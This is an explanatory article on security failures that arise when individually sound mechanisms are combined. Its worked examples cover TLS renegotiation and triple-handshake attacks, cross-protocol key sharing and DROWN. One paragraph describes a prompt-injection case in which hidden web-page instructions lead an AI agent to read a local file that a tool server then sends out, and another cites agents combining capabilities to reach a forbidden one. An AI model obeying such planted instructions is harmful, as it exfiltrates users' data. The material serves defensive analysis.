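# Security failures when independently sound mechanisms are combined

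## What it means for a mechanism to be sound, and how a combination can still fail

In computer security, a composition failure is the loss of a property that the designers wanted a whole system to have, even though every mechanism in the system meets its own specification. A mechanism is a part of a system that enforces or proves one security property, such as a password check or a counter that only goes up. In large systems, separate teams usually build and check the mechanisms, and somebody then connects them, hoping that the checks still hold. McCullough showed in 1987 that, under several standard definitions of confidentiality, two systems can each meet the definition and still leak information once connected, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts. The same problem occurs with cryptographic protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers identify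 each other and agree on keys. Canetti (2006), in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, attributes it to unexpected interactions among protocols that run in the same system.

The problem now affects AI chips, because some proposals would put three mechanisms on one chip. Licensing prevents the chip from working, or from working at full speed, without a signed permission that names the chip and sets an allowance. Metering counts the chip's use in clock cycles, operations or another unit. Attestation gives a remote party a signed report of the chip's identity, firmware or configuration. A team can design each mechanism well and still not know how the three behave together.

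### A signed challenge

*Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) uses a small protocol as its running example, which introduces most of the vocabulary. Bob wants to know that he is talking to Alice and that she is answering him now. He sends her a nonce, a value used only once. Alice signs the nonce together with both their names and sends the result back. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the signature is valid, Bob concludes that Alice answered him after he asked. A handshake is an opening exchange in which two parties establish who they are and usually also agree on keys.

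Bob can be wrong in two ways. A thief who has Alice's key can forge her signature on the nonce. And if Bob sends the same nonce twice, an attacker who recorded Alice's first answer can replay it, passing off an old but genuine message as a new one. Mittal and Thakkar find that to exclude both attacks, Bob has to trust that Alice's key is uncompromised and that the nonce is fresh. The safety of Bob's own signing key doesn't affect his conclusion.

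The names in the signed message also matter, because without them an attacker could give Bob a signature that Alice made for somebody else. An attacker who relays or alters messages between two parties is called a man in the middle. PKINIT, an extension of the login system Kerberos, was already widely used in 2005 when researchers found that an insider could relay a client's request to the server under his own identity and learn the session keys. They proposed putting the client's identity into the server's signature. Such a link, which ties a proof to the exact session, device or data it authenticates, is called a binding.

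### Soundness is a promise with conditions

Bob's conclusion has the form "property P holds if assumption A holds." An assumption is a condition on the surroundings that a mechanism needs but does not itself enforce. A mechanism is sound if it provides P whenever A holds, no matter how it fails when A is false.

Datta, Franklin and colleagues turn this into a proof rule in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security*. If a component has property P under assumption A, and every interface open to other programs, including hostile ones, leaves A true, then the component has P whatever else is running. Because the second premise covers every interface, it must be checked again whenever a designer adds one.

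Datta and colleagues call a property local if it concerns only the actions of a single component, for instance "Bob acknowledges only messages that he has received". Local properties still hold when other components are added. The property "if Alice receives an acknowledgement from Bob, then Bob received her message" is not local, because it involves both of them. It holds when only Alice's and Bob's programs are running, but fails once a third program can send messages under Bob's name, even though the first two programs are unchanged. Most security properties that people want can fail in this way.

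A composition failure can take two forms. The first is a broken assumption, where a mechanism that is working as specified makes another mechanism's assumption false. The second is an unowned property, where all the assumptions hold and all the mechanisms meet their guarantees, but the property wanted of the whole system does not follow from those guarantees and is not in any mechanism's specification.

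### Broken assumptions

Four bits are enough to show a broken assumption. A one-time pad is a random secret key as long as the message. As Joy of Cryptography's *One-time pad* sets out, the sender encrypts by XOR, which gives 1 where the bits of message and pad differ and 0 where they agree. Take two messages, 1010 and 0110, and the pad 1001:

```
1010 XOR 1001 = 0011
0110 XOR 1001 = 1111
```

An eavesdropper who sees only 0011 learns nothing about the message beyond its length. For each of the 16 possible messages, exactly one pad produces 0011, and all pads are equally likely. The same goes for someone who sees only 1111. Someone who sees both can combine them:

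```
0011 XOR 1111 = 1100
1010 XOR 0110 = 1100
```

The pad has cancelled out, leaving the XOR of the two messages. The eavesdropper knows that the messages differ in the first two bits and agree in the last two. Only 16 of the 256 possible pairs of messages are left, and anyone who correctly guesses one message can work out the other.

The one-time pad provides perfect secrecy if the pad is random, secret and used only once. Each sender here encrypted correctly, but the second use broke the last condition for both of them, and neither could have noticed this from his own encryption alone. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) gives an even simpler example in which one system encrypts a message and publishes the ciphertext, while another encrypts a message and publishes the key. Each system keeps its message confidential unless someone runs both on the same message with the same key.

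Datta and colleagues report a real case involving attestation. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-proof chip with registers that software can append to but not rewrite. In the standard boot protocol, each program that loads another first records the new program's hash, a short fingerprint, in those registers. The module signs the registers, and a remote party compares the hashes with known ones. The scheme works only if no unrecorded program can append to the registers, which was true of the original hardware. A later extension of the standard added an instruction, latelaunch, that starts an unrecorded program with full access to the module. That program can append the hashes of trusted software that never ran. When Datta and colleagues modelled the module's instructions as interfaces, the proof failed at latelaunch.

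Defences inside a processor can also conflict. When a processor reaches a branch in a program, it predicts which way the branch will go, runs ahead (speculative execution), and discards the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can read. *DualGuard* (Dang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a compiler adds one defence for ordinary execution and another for speculative execution. The first, a bounds checker called Baggy, checks each memory access so that a program cannot read past the end of an array. The second, Speculative Load Hardening (SLH), corrupts the address of an access whenever the processor has mispredicted a branch.

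If the compiler applies SLH first, Baggy's test adds a new branch that SLH does not cover, and the processor can mispredict that branch and read past the end. If the compiler applies Baggy first, SLH covers the new branch. But Baggy also relies on the hardware to reject malformed addresses, and some processors can skip that check while executing speculatively, so this order is unsafe too.

Dang and colleagues prove that two sound mechanisms give both kinds of protection if the one that comes last introduces no new violations of the kind the other prevents. In the second order, SLH comes last and meets that requirement, but it is no longer sound. Its guarantee assumes that every bad access comes from a wrongly guessed branch, and Baggy has introduced a dependence on something else.

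### Properties that nobody specified

Canetti uses a sealed-bid auction to illustrate a system that needs a property that no component guarantees. Each bidder publishes a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, and all of them open their commitments when bidding ends. A commitment scheme guarantees that nobody can read the bid before it is opened and that the bidder cannot change it. In Pedersen's scheme, the commitment to a bid *x* is *c* = *g*^*x* · *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is random. A rival who does not know *x* can multiply *c* by *g* and publish the result, which is a valid commitment to *x* + 1. When the honest bidder reveals *x* and *r*, the rival reveals *x* + 1 and *r*, and outbids the honest bidder by one. Both guarantees hold throughout, but the auction also requires the bids to be independent of each other, which a commitment scheme does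 not guarantee.

The same gap exists in AI agents, programs in which a language model calls outside tools through published protocols. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an attack that the security firm Snyk described. One tool server fetches a web page with hidden instructions, the agent follows them and uses a second server to read a local file, and the first server then sends the contents out. Every message is valid, but no component is responsible for enforcing the rule that text from the web must not authorise access to files. Zheng and colleagues built eight models of combined protocols, wrote down 43 security obligations that cross the boundary between the protocols, and found counterexamples to 30 of them.

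That doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail, because the models are small and the researchers derived the obligations themselves. None of the five protocols passed all its checks alone, so some of the 30 may not be composition failures in the strict sense. The evidence is firmer that no protocol in the set made anyone responsible for securing the bridge.

### What is not a composition failure

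The pad can also illustrate how composition failure differs from other kinds of failure. If a program fails to encrypt the last bit, it has a coding error, which a reviewer can find by examining that program alone. If a spy photographs the pad, the key has been stolen. This also breaks an assumption, but the cause is a thief rather than another mechanism working as intended. If the receiver passes each message on in a cipher that a clerk could crack in an afternoon, that cipher is the system's weakest link, and it would be just as weak in any other system. If a fire destroys every station's pads, the failure has a common cause, because one event disables several parts at once without any part interfering with another.

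During the Second World War, the company that made the KGB's one-time pads produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. The duplicates went to distant users to reduce the risk. American analysts still found many of the matches, and in the VENONA project they read at least parts of about 3,000 messages, according to the National Security Agency's account, Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*.

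Whether this was a composition failure depends on where the system ends and what each component's specification contains, so an analyst has to state both before using the term. If the system consists only of the clerks and their cipher, it was a composition failure, because a clerk who used every page exactly once could still have the same page as someone else. But the factory is also part of the system, and its job was to supply pages fit for one use. By supplying duplicates it missed its specification, so the failure was in one component, and the Almanac likewise describes a manufacturing error. Had the factory's orders never mentioned duplicates, it would have met its specification, and this would have been a composition failure.

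### Sequence, nesting, parallel runs and shared state

What can go wrong also depends on how the mechanisms are combined. They can run in sequence, where one finishes before the next begins; nested, where one runs from start to finish while another pauses, like a subroutine; or in parallel, where their messages interleave. Canetti's theorem for the basic definition of protocol security shows that the guarantee still holds under sequence and simple nesting but can fail once two runs overlap.

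His example of an overlap uses only one protocol, run twice. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that it holds a secret without revealing it. The example adds an unusual ending, in which the prover sets a puzzle and the verifier returns an answer together with a puzzle of its own. If the answer is right, the prover reveals the secret. Otherwise, it solves the verifier's puzzle. A single run reveals nothing, since the verifier can neither solve such puzzles nor recognise a solution. But with two runs open at once, the verifier can take the puzzle it received in run two and submit it as its own in run one. The prover solves it, and the verifier returns that solution in run two and obtains the secret.

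Mechanisms may also share state, such as a key, a counter or a register, and then even good timing may not protect them. Canetti takes a secure key-exchange protocol and adds an instruction to reply "yes" to any message containing the correct key and "no" to any other guess. Nobody can guess the key, so the protocol is still secure by itself. But suppose the parties then use the key once, as a one-time pad, to send either "buy" or "sell". An eavesdropper can XOR the ciphertext with "buy" and submit the result as a guess at the key. If the reply is "yes", the message was "buy"; otherwise it was "sell".

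### Why separate review misses these failures

A joint state is the condition of several mechanisms at one moment, such as "license valid, meter at zero, firmware out of date". It differs from shared state, although Canetti uses "joint state" for shared variables. Suppose a chip's license can be absent, valid, expired or revoked; its meter can be at zero, below its limit or at its limit; and its firmware can be current, out of date, unrecognised or awaiting a restart. Reviewers who each take one mechanism have 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 states to check in total. The chip can be in up to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 joint states, fewer if the design makes some of them impossible. Reviewing in pairs covers 12 + 16 + 12 = 40 combinations but never checks all three conditions together. Zheng and colleagues stopped at pairs because triples would have multiplied the states their model checker had to search.

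Checking the joint states takes less work than their number suggests, because most are harmless and one argument can often cover a whole family of them. But a reviewer with only one mechanism's specification cannot tell which ones are harmless. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) adds that even careful proofs may not combine, because different teams state their guarantees and threat models differently.

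*Attacks on Local Searching Tools* (2011) points out that attackers have an easier job than engineers. Google Desktop, a program that searched a user's own files, inserted local results into web searches. Java let small programs in web pages make a limited set of network connections. Each policy was reasonable on its own, but together they let a hostile web page obtain the local results. The attacker needed only one odd combination of features, while the engineers would have had to consider every combination.

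Evidence that each part of a system is secure is not enough to show that the whole is secure. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) establishes this for programs on processors that guess in several ways at once. Some programs are secure under each kind of guessing alone but insecure under the combination, although any program that is secure under the combination is also secure under each kind alone.

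*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately small example in which two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, reach it by combining what they have. The paper concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee about the system, however carefully they are designed. This is correct when validation covers only the components. Proofs about components are still useful, since Datta and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both derive guarantees for a whole system from them. Each derivation also relies on a premise about how one component affects another, and checking that premise requires someone who has read both specifications.

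## Authentication that is not tied to the data it vouches for

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures web connections, has two parts. In the handshake, a client and a server agree on keys, and the server proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement from a recognised authority that a public key belongs to a named site. The record layer then encrypts the data and detects any alteration. Programs built on TLS mostly treat it as a pipe, writing bytes at one end and reading them at the other.

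The handshake shows only that somebody holds the keys, so the client usually identifies itself through a separate mechanism: a password, a cookie (a token that a browser returns with each request to a site) or a certificate of its own. The server then has to decide which data that login covers. Researchers showed in 2009, and again in 2014 after a repair, that an attacker could make a server apply a victim's login to data the attacker had sent.

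### How the handshake works

In the versions of TLS that these attacks concern, a full handshake runs roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a hello that contains a nonce.
2. The server replies with its own nonce, an identifier for the session and its certificate.
3. The client sends key material, and both sides compute a master secret from it and the two nonces. All the connection's keys come from the master secret.
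4. Each side sends a Finished message containing its verify data, a short hash of the handshake messages so far, keyed with the master secret. If somebody altered a message on the way, the hashes differ and the handshake fails.

Either side can later start a new handshake on the same connection, which is called renegotiation. The current keys encrypt its messages, and both sides switch to new keys when it ends. A web server that did not request a client certificate at the start might renegotiate to get one when a visitor opens a protected directory.

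### The renegotiation attack of 2009

*Renegotiating TLS* (Ray and Dispensa, 2009) describes how an attacker can insert text before a victim's request. Suppose Alice wants to order from a pizza shop and Eve controls the network between them.

1. Alice's browser sends its hello to the shop. Eve holds it back.
2. Eve completes a handshake of her own with the shop.
3. Over that connection she sends the start of a request and leaves its last line unfinished.
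4. She forwards Alice's hello through the same connection. The shop treats it as a renegotiation and answers, and Eve passes the messages back and forth until the handshake is complete.
5. Alice's browser sends its request under the new keys, which Eve does not have. The shop appends it to what Eve sent earlier.

The pizza comes from Giesen, Kohlar and Stebila (2013), in *On the Security of TLS Renegotiation*. In a shortened version of their example, Eve sends these two lines, with no line break after the second:

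```
GET /order?deliverTo=Eve HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore:
```

Alice's browser then sends an ordinary request with her cookie, and the shop reads everything as one request:

```
GET /order?deliverTo=Eve HTTP/1.1
X-Ignore: GET /menu HTTP/1.1
Cookie: account=Alice
```

Web servers ignore header lines they do not recognise, so the server ignores Alice's own request line. It still accepts her cookie, so it charges Alice for Eve's pizza.

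Both handshakes were correct. Eve's was an ordinary anonymous handshake. She changed nothing in Alice's, so the verify data matched at both ends and Alice received the shop's genuine certificate. The encryption also kept Eve from reading what Alice sent. But Alice's browser took part in one handshake and the shop in two, and neither could detect the discrepancy because nothing in the later handshake depended on the earlier one.

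Client certificates did not help. A server often has to read a request from an unidentified client before it can tell whether it needs a certificate. HTTP, the protocol for web requests, had no status code that told a browser to send the request again over the newly authenticated connection. Servers therefore renegotiated, checked the certificate and applied it retroactively to the request they were holding. Ray and Dispensa call this the "authentication gap". They demonstrated attacks on recent versions of the Apache and Microsoft IIS web servers. When the client's side started the renegotiation, the attack needed no particular server configuration.

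The problem also went beyond the web. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010) describes a variant for mail servers. The attacker sends a command that writes text to a place he can read. The victim's mail program then sends its password, which the server writes there as the text.

Whether TLS itself was at fault depends partly on definitions. Giesen and colleagues regard this as an attack on how applications process data, not strictly on TLS. Ray and Dispensa mostly blame incomplete or vague specifications of how TLS and application protocols interact. On either view it was a composition failure. The shop's cookie check was sound on the assumption that one party had sent the whole request, but renegotiation, working as specified, made that assumption false.

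### Carrying one handshake into the next

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the TLS standard, published the repair by Rescorla and colleagues as RFC 5746. It adds a field to the client and server hello messages. The field is empty in the first handshake on a connection. In a renegotiation, the client fills it with its 12 bytes of verify data from the previous handshake on that connection, and the server replies with both sides' verify data, 24 bytes in all. Each side compares what it receives with what it saved and aborts if the values differ.

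If Eve now forwards Alice's hello, the field is empty because Alice's browser is making its first handshake. The shop expects the verify data from its handshake with Eve, so it aborts. Eve knows that value, but if she wrote it into Alice's hello, Alice and the shop would hash different messages and their Finished messages would not match.

The repair was harder to deploy than to design. A client that connects to a server without the repair cannot tell whether it is under attack, because the attack looks to the client like a single normal handshake. It can either disconnect, which cuts it off from many servers that are harmless because they never renegotiate, or continue and accept the risk. Rescorla and colleagues concede that no client behaviour gives both guaranteed security and full compatibility during the transition. In a July 2013 survey that Giesen and colleagues cite, 82% of TLS websites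 supported the repair, 9% still allowed insecure renegotiation and 9% did not renegotiate.

RFC 5746 also leaves much to the application. Either side may present a different certificate during renegotiation, and a program that checked the first certificate may not check the new one. Many programs receive the data as a plain stream of bytes and cannot tell which bytes arrived before the renegotiation.

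### What the proofs covered

Cryptographers had proved parts of TLS secure before 2009, and in 2012 Jager and colleagues gave the first full proof for one unmodified configuration of it. These proofs did not establish whether renegotiation was safe. In the 2012 model, a session is one handshake followed by data, so there is no later handshake that could be mismatched with an earlier one.

Giesen and colleagues extended the model to sessions with several phases, each consisting of a handshake and the data sent under its keys. They then defined three levels of security:

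- In multi-phase security, whenever a party accepts a phase, its partner has some phase with the same handshake messages. The phases need not be linked to each other.
- In renegotiation security, the partner's phase must also have the same number, and the handshakes and data of all earlier phases must match. This has to hold even if the attacker obtained the session keys of an earlier phase while that phase was active.
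- Weak renegotiation security requires the same match, but only against attackers who did not obtain those keys while the phase was active.

The pizza attack shows why the phase number matters. Alice's first handshake matches the shop's second, so each has a partner and multi-phase security holds. But the phase numbers differ, and the shop has an earlier phase that Alice has never seen. TLS without the repair therefore lacks even weak renegotiation security.

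Giesen and colleagues proved that TLS with the repair has weak renegotiation security in a configuration called TLS_DHE_DSS. Their proof relies on multi-phase security. If two parties complete a renegotiation, they agree on the verify data of the previous handshake. If their previous handshakes differed, two different transcripts must have produced the same verify data, which should almost never happen. If an attacker can break multi-phase security with probability at most ε₁, and the function that computes the verify data with probability at most ε₂, then an attacker can break weak renegotiation security with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

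Giesen and colleagues could not simply add the repair to the existing proof of the core protocol, because the repair changes the hello messages and sends the old verify data again in a new place. The existing proof had assumed neither. They first had to show that TLS stays secure even if its hellos contain arbitrary extra text and an attacker learns the verify data. For TLS_DHE_DSS, this required changing only a few lines of the old proof.

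The repaired protocol still lacks full renegotiation security. An attacker who has the current session keys can alter data messages without changing their number, and the parties will renegotiate without noticing, because RFC 5746 compares only the handshakes, not the data sent between them. Giesen and colleagues proposed adding a hash of that data to the client's hello, and proved that this provides full renegotiation security. They said the existing repair may be good enough in practice, which seems right, since an attacker with current session keys can already do a lot of damage. Their model did not include session resumption, which they left as an open problem.

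### The triple handshake attack of 2014

Resumption lets a client return to a server without repeating the full handshake. Both sides keep the old master secret. The client sends a new nonce and the old session identifier, the server replies with its own new nonce, and both derive fresh keys from the stored secret. They exchange Finished messages but no certificates, on the assumption that only the original two parties can know the secret.

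*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed that this reasoning was wrong and that the error defeated the protection in RFC 5746. In the attack, Eve wants to impersonate Alice at a bank that uses client certificates. Eve runs a website with a valid certificate, and Alice visits it.

Eve begins by giving both connections the same master secret. TLS computed it like this, where PRF is a function whose output nobody can predict without the secret input:

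```
master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret",
                    client nonce + server nonce)
```

When Alice's browser connects, Eve opens a connection to the bank and forwards the hello messages in both directions, so both connections have the same nonces and session identifier. She replaces the bank's certificate with her own. In the RSA version of the handshake, Alice's browser then picks a random pre-master secret and encrypts it with Eve's public key. Eve decrypts it, re-encrypts it with the bank's public key and sends it on. Both connections now derive the same master secret, because they use the same pre-master secret and nonces. Neither Alice nor the bank has been deceived so far, since each knows that it is connected to Eve. The two handshake transcripts contain different certificates, so their verify data still differ.

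A client that refuses RSA can use Diffie–Hellman, in which each side picks a secret exponent and sends a number *g* raised to that exponent, modulo a prime *p*. TLS let the server choose *p*. The bank sends *g*, *p* and its public value *P* = *g*^*s* mod *p*, where *s* is its secret. Eve passes on *g* and *P* but replaces *p* with *P*(*P* − 1), which is not prime. Because *P*² − *P* = *P*(*P* − 1), *P*² leaves a remainder of *P* when divided by the new modulus, and so does every higher power of *P*. With *P* = 5 the modulus is 20, and both 25 and 125 leave 5. Alice's browser raises *P* to its secret exponent, so it gets *P* whatever exponent it picked. Eve sends the bank *g* as the client's public value, so the bank computes *g*^*s* mod *p*, which is also *P*. A client could defeat this attack by checking that the modulus is prime, but no mainstream implementation checked fully because doing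 so was too slow.

Next, Alice's browser reconnects to Eve's site and resumes its session. Eve resumes hers with the bank and forwards every message unchanged. Eve still knows the keys, and the two transcripts are now identical, including the verify data, because resumption exchanges no certificates and both sessions share the same master secret.

Eve now sends the bank a request of her choice for a page that requires a client certificate. The bank starts a renegotiation, which Eve relays to Alice. RFC 5746 requires both hellos to carry the verify data from the previous handshake, but those values are the same on both connections, so the check passes. Alice's browser signs with her certificate to authenticate to Eve's site, and the bank accepts the signature. Eve does not learn the new keys and drops out, but the bank attributes her earlier request to Alice, as the pizza shop did in 2009.

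RFC 5746 linked each renegotiation to the handshake before it, as its text required, and relied on verify data to tell one connection from another. Resumption made verify data unreliable for this purpose, because an abbreviated handshake authenticates only the master secret, which did not depend on the server's identity. *TLS Triple Handshakes* (2014), a post on the ImperialViolet blog from the day of the disclosure, states that "the TLS handshake hashes in too little information, and always has."

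The proofs had not covered this combination either. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, most proofs of the handshake ignored both resumption and renegotiation. One included resumption without renegotiation, and Giesen and colleagues included renegotiation without resumption. One proof included both, but left it to the application to handle a change of handshake correctly.

The attack was fairly narrow in practice. The bank had to request certificates through renegotiation, which few sites did other than banks, certificate authorities and private-network services. Alice had to be willing to use the same certificate at Eve's site, and her software had to accept a change in the server's certificate during a connection. The vast majority of the browsers, mail programs and other clients that Bhargavan and colleagues tested accepted this change silently. Making clients reject it was the easiest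 way to prevent the attack, and several browser makers soon did so. According to ImperialViolet, there was no need to panic because most users had never used a client certificate.

### Logins inside a tunnel

Failures of this kind predate the 2009 attack. On many wireless networks, a laptop opens a TLS tunnel to the network's server and then logs in through the tunnel with a separate protocol. A 2005 paper by Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg described how a man in the middle can exploit this. The attacker opens his own tunnel to the real server and gets the victim to run the login with him, perhaps by posing as a wireless access point. He then forwards the login messages through his tunnel. The server receives a correct login through a secure tunnel and treats both as coming from the same person.

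Designers responded with channel binding, in which the login includes a value taken from the TLS connection it runs over. If the victim and the server are on different connections, their values should differ and the login should fail. Bhargavan and colleagues showed that the triple handshake technique also broke several of these bindings, because the values match once Eve has synchronised and resumed the two connections.

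One widely used value, tls-unique, is the first Finished message of the latest handshake. SCRAM, a password protocol for mail and chat, includes it in the login. After the resumption, tls-unique is the same on both of Eve's connections, so she can forward Alice's SCRAM messages to the real server and log in as Alice. Channel ID, an extension in Google's Chrome browser, used a signature over the handshake to stop thieves from using stolen cookies. Eve could reuse that signature after a resumption because the handshakes were the same.

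The wireless protocol PEAP failed in a slightly different way. It mixed a key from the TLS tunnel with a key from the inner login:

```
session keys = PRF(tunnel key, inner key)
```

PEAP mixes the tunnel key with the key from the inner login, so only somebody who took part in both exchanges should know the result. Eve can synchronise the tunnels and let Alice's login pass through, but she never learns the inner key and cannot read what follows. However, PEAP's fast reconnect feature resumed the tunnel, skipped the inner login and filled the inner key with zeros. Eve can therefore reconnect on her own and compute the session keys from the tunnel key alone, and the server will treat her as Alice. Mixing the keys was sound if each tunnel key was unique, but TLS did not guarantee that.

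### Binding the master secret to the handshake

All these attacks begin with two connections that share a master secret, so the most economical repair was to make that impossible. Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*, replaced the two nonces in the formula with a hash of the handshake itself:

```
master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret",
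                    session hash)
```

The session hash covers every handshake message from the client's hello to the client's key material, including both nonces, the choice of algorithms and any certificates. Alice's transcript contains Eve's certificate, while the bank's contains its own, so the hashes and therefore the master secrets differ. If Eve then forwards a resumption, the Finished messages do not verify and the attack fails. PEAP and similar protocols gain this protection without being changed. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the extension as RFC 7627 in September 2015.

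Like RFC 5746, the extension works only if the parties insist on it, because Eve takes part in both handshakes and can decline it in each. The specification therefore advises clients and servers to refuse handshakes that lack the extension. Any that continue without it must not use the master secret for application-level logins. A client that resumes such a session must then disable renegotiation.

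TLS 1.3, which followed in 2018, removed renegotiation. It also removed the RSA key exchange in which only the client contributes the secret, and it no longer lets servers choose their own Diffie–Hellman modulus. Its connection keys depend on the handshake transcript without needing an extension. A server can still request a client certificate after the handshake, but the client's signature then covers the original handshake. Researchers formally analysed the design while it was still a draft. The RFC Editor has since marked the 2015 specification as obsolete, although older versions of TLS still need the binding it introduced.

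### What a binding leaves out

As this history shows, a proof of identity should include a value that identifies whatever the receiver will take the proof to cover, and the receiver should compare that value with its own. In TLS, the proof should cover a connection and its data; for a GPU's attestation report, it might be the machine that contains the GPU. The value must also be unique, and tls-unique failed because its values were not always unique.

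A binding protects only the data included in it. The session hash must be computed before the Finished messages, so it omits anything the server sends later in the handshake. This includes the session ticket, an encrypted record that some servers give the client to store for its next visit. Bhargavan and colleagues warned that a man in the middle may be able to make a client store a ticket meant for another session. They knew of no attack that used this, but advised careful analysis of any application that keeps extra information in its tickets. The hash function must also be strong enough that an attacker can't find two handshakes with the same hash, because the binding wouldn't distinguish them.

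Even a complete binding fails if the receiver ignores it. TLS authenticates the end of a data stream with a closing message, so that a program can tell whether the stream was cut short. Many programs did not check for it. A site can add the word "secure" after a login cookie's value to tell the browser never to send the cookie unencrypted. Bhargavan and colleagues found that an attacker could pad a response so that a TLS fragment ended just before that word, then break the connection. Chrome, Opera and Safari accepted the incomplete response, in which every byte was authentic, and stored the cookie without the restriction. The attacker then sent the user to an unencrypted page and read the cookie when the browser returned it. The attack worked against Google accounts.

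## Protocols that share a key

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed a piece of text, but not for what purpose. If Alice uses one key in two protocols, a message that she signs honestly in the first may also be valid in the second. An attacker who sends that message in the second protocol can pass for Alice without forging anything. In the TLS attacks above, both connections ran the same protocol, but protocols that share a key may have different designers who never considered each other's work.

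### The chosen protocol attack

*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) showed that an attacker can design a new protocol to break a target protocol that uses the same keys. The new protocol can be very strong by itself and still break the target.

Bob's signed challenge, in which Alice signs both their names and Bob's nonce, can serve as the target. Now suppose that Eve runs a shop and designs a protocol for confirming orders. The shop sends an order reference, which can be any text, and Alice signs her name followed by the reference. The shop never uses a reference twice, so a valid signature proves that Alice confirmed that particular order. This protocol is also sound, but Alice uses the same key for both:

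1. Eve tells Bob that she is Alice, and Bob replies with the nonce 7351.
2. Eve's shop sends Alice the order reference "Bob, 7351".
3. Alice confirms the order by signing "Alice, Bob, 7351".
4. Eve forwards the signature to Bob.

Bob finds the right names, a fresh nonce and a valid signature, so he accepts Eve as Alice. His protocol relies on Alice signing text of this form only when she is answering him, but she also signs such text in the order protocol.

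Eve can attack other protocols the same way. She finds the message that the target protocol accepts as proof, then designs a protocol in which people have an innocent reason to produce it. Such a protocol exists for any target, provided that the two share some secret. A proof about one protocol in isolation therefore cannot show that its keys are safe to use elsewhere. In practice, Eve also has to persuade people to use their existing keys with her protocol, which is easier if many applications already use one certificate or identity card.

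### A search among published protocols

Eve's protocol was designed to do harm, so it is weak evidence about protocols designed in good faith. In *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks* (2006), Cas Cremers tested 30 protocols from the research literature. Cremers assumed that they had similar key structures and ran in the same environment, and searched for new attacks that this made possible. The search used Scyther, a tool that can find attacks automatically or prove a protocol correct, according to the University of Oxford's *Cas Cremers* page. Twenty-three of the 30 were vulnerable to an attack that used another protocol in the set.

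A protocol counted as vulnerable if any partner in the set could break it, and few real systems run these particular protocols with the same keys, so the result does not estimate how many deployed systems are vulnerable. But nobody had designed the partners to break other protocols, so accidental conflicts are evidently common once keys are shared. *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols* later repeated this kind of search with another tool, the Tamarin prover, and found further attacks.

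### DROWN: an old protocol with a current key

SSLv2 is a 1990s predecessor of TLS with severe known flaws. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could use a server that still supported SSLv2 to decrypt modern TLS connections, even those to a different server with the same RSA key. Leaving SSLv2 enabled on servers had seemed harmless because most modern clients refuse to use it.

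Before the client encrypts the pre-master secret in the RSA handshake, it pads the secret to this form, in which 00 and 02 are byte values:

```
00 02 [random non-zero bytes] 00 [secret]
```

RSA encrypts a padded message *m* as *c* = *m*^*e* mod *N*, where *e* and *N* are public. Anyone can choose a number *s* and multiply *c* by *s*^*e* to get a ciphertext for *m* · *s* without knowing *m*. In 1998 Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker can use this to recover *m* if the server reveals whether a decrypted message starts with 00 02. Each "yes" confines *m* · *s* mod *N* to a narrow range, and after enough of them only one *m* fits. Cryptographers call a server that reveals this an oracle.

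TLS servers defended themselves by replacing the secret with random bytes if the padding was wrong, then continuing. The server then waited for the client to prove that it knew the secret. An attacker could not do this whether or not the padding was right, so good and bad guesses failed in the same way.

An SSLv2 server, by contrast, sends an encrypted reply before the client has proved anything. SSLv2 also offered "export" ciphers, which designers had deliberately weakened to satisfy export rules and which keep only five bytes of the key secret. These two features are enough to build an oracle:

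1. The attacker sends a ciphertext to the SSLv2 server and saves the encrypted reply.
2. He tries all 2^40 values of the five secret bytes until one decrypts the reply correctly.
3. He sends the same ciphertext again. If the padding was right, the server recovers the same five bytes, and the attacker's value decrypts the new reply as well. If the padding was wrong, the server has picked new random bytes and the value fails.

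The defence against Bleichenbacher's attack, correctly implemented, is what gives the answer away.

A TLS secret is 48 bytes long, but the SSLv2 server expects five. Multiplying the padded message by a fraction such as 7/8 sometimes produces one that the server accepts; for that fraction and a 2,048-bit key, the chance is about 1 in 7,774. With a suitable set of fractions, the attacker could expect to decrypt about one in 1,000 recorded TLS connections. This took about 40,000 connections to the SSLv2 server and 2^50 trial decryptions. Aviram and colleagues completed the decryptions in under eight hours on rented computers for $440. The attack worked even though the victim's browser never used SSLv2, and it did not reveal the server's private key.

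Aviram and colleagues scanned the internet in January and February 2016 and found that 17% of web servers using TLS also supported SSLv2, but 33% had a key that some SSLv2 server exposed. About 5.5 million servers were therefore vulnerable only because another service had the same key. That service could be a mail server, since 28% of servers on the main mail port supported SSLv2. Mail servers commonly send messages unencrypted when they cannot agree on a cipher, so their operators reasoned that even bad encryption was better than none. This made sense for mail, but supporting SSLv2 endangered any website with the same key.

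DROWN was only partly a composition failure, because SSLv2 and its export ciphers were weak by themselves. A bug in the OpenSSL library also left SSLv2 available on servers whose operators thought they had disabled it. A faster version of the attack, which took less than a minute on one processor core, relied on other coding errors in OpenSSL, but the slower version worked against any correct implementation of SSLv2 with export ciphers. TLS could use the old padding safely only if every server with the key concealed whether the padding was right, and SSLv2 servers revealed it.

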